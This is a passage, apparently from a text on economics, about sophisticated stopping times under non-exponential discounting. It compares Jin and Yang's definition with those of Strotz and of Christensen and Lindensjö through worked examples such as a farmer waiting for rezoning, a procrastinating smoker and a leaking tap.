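With no deadline, the farmer with the steep discount function had no stationary pure equilibrium, but the sophisticated time exists and can be found with one cut. The cut falls in the high state, where she always sells. No cut ever falls in the low state, because selling next year is worth 1.26 there and selling now is worth 1. The solution is to wait for rezoning.

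Each low-state self values that plan at 0.61, though she could sell at once for 1. Under the definition she still waits, because it requires only that some later stopping time up to the limit be at least as good as selling now, and "sell next year" is. Next year's self will not sell either, for the same reason, but the test does not depend on what she does.

The solution is therefore the same as the naive farmer's. It depends on the discount function only through δ(1). Reducing the later weights to almost nothing would lower the value of waiting for rezoning to 0.45, but the definition would still prescribe waiting. In Huang and Zhou's two-state example, the definition also prescribes waiting for state 2, even when the later weights are so small that waiting is worth less than the 1 from stopping.

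### What the weaker test leaves out

In discrete time, Jin and Yang strengthen the usual condition for stopping and weaken the one for waiting. A self stops only if stopping is better than what later selves would do and better than all the earlier alternatives. To wait, a self needs only some attractive later plan, whether or not later selves would carry it out.

Christensen and Lindensjö's method uses almost the same cuts, but it also requires every waiting self to prefer the final rule to stopping, which they call "more than a technical regularity assumption". Jin and Yang drop that requirement, so they have a solution in problems where Christensen and Lindensjö's method finds none. In several of the earlier examples, some self would refuse to follow it:

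| Problem | Sophisticated time | Self who would object | Value of waiting | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … | Never sell | Day 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two middle states, A and B | Never stop | A | 0 | 1 |
| Five prices with a penalty on risk | Hold at 1 and at 6 | Price of 1 | 0.969 | 1 |

Never selling satisfies the definition for the seller with the ever-improving offers, even though it is the worst possible outcome and the seller's preferences do not change over time. It qualifies because every self can get a better offer by waiting until tomorrow.

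Costs lead to similar results. Under Jin and Yang's definition, a sophisticated smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow never quits if there is no deadline, just like a naive one. The same happens with the leaking tap. If its owner also discounts by 0.1 per cent a day, never repairing it has a finite cost of about 60, while a repair today costs only 1. The sophisticated time is still "never" because a repair tomorrow always looks cheaper.

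For the partners with discount rates of 5 and 55 per cent, a short delay is attractive whenever the running cost is below 0.30, so under the solution they wait at least until the cost reaches that level. At a running cost of 0.25, waiting that long costs them at least 1.12, although they could end the project for 1.

Strotz's sophisticated agent chooses among the plans that later selves would follow. Jin and Yang's agent considers a later self only if that self would stop even when free to choose everything that happens next, up to the current limit. This gives the owner of the cask enough foresight, but not the farmer.

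The definition gives a unique solution once we specify what the agent does when indifferent between stopping and continuing. Jin and Yang assume that the agent continues, and another version has the agent stop. When preferences are time-consistent and an optimal stopping time exists, Jin and Yang's version selects the latest optimal stopping time.

Jin and Yang's definition can also avoid poor equilibria. In an example from Christensen and Lindensjö, a Brownian motion moves between 0 and 1 until it reaches either end, where stopping is worth 1. For a self at y, stopping at any other point x is worth −|x − y|. Stopping immediately in every state is an equilibrium worth 0, because if a self waits only briefly, the next self will stop a little further away, which has negative value for the first self. Waiting to reach an end is also an equilibrium, worth 1, and the definition selects this one.

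No pure equilibrium stops later than the sophisticated time, even when some selves would reject that time. This is because every pure equilibrium, including one whose rule depends on the date, gives an approachable time, and the sophisticated time is the largest approachable time. For example, the farmer sells no later than the year of rezoning under either of the two alternating rules.
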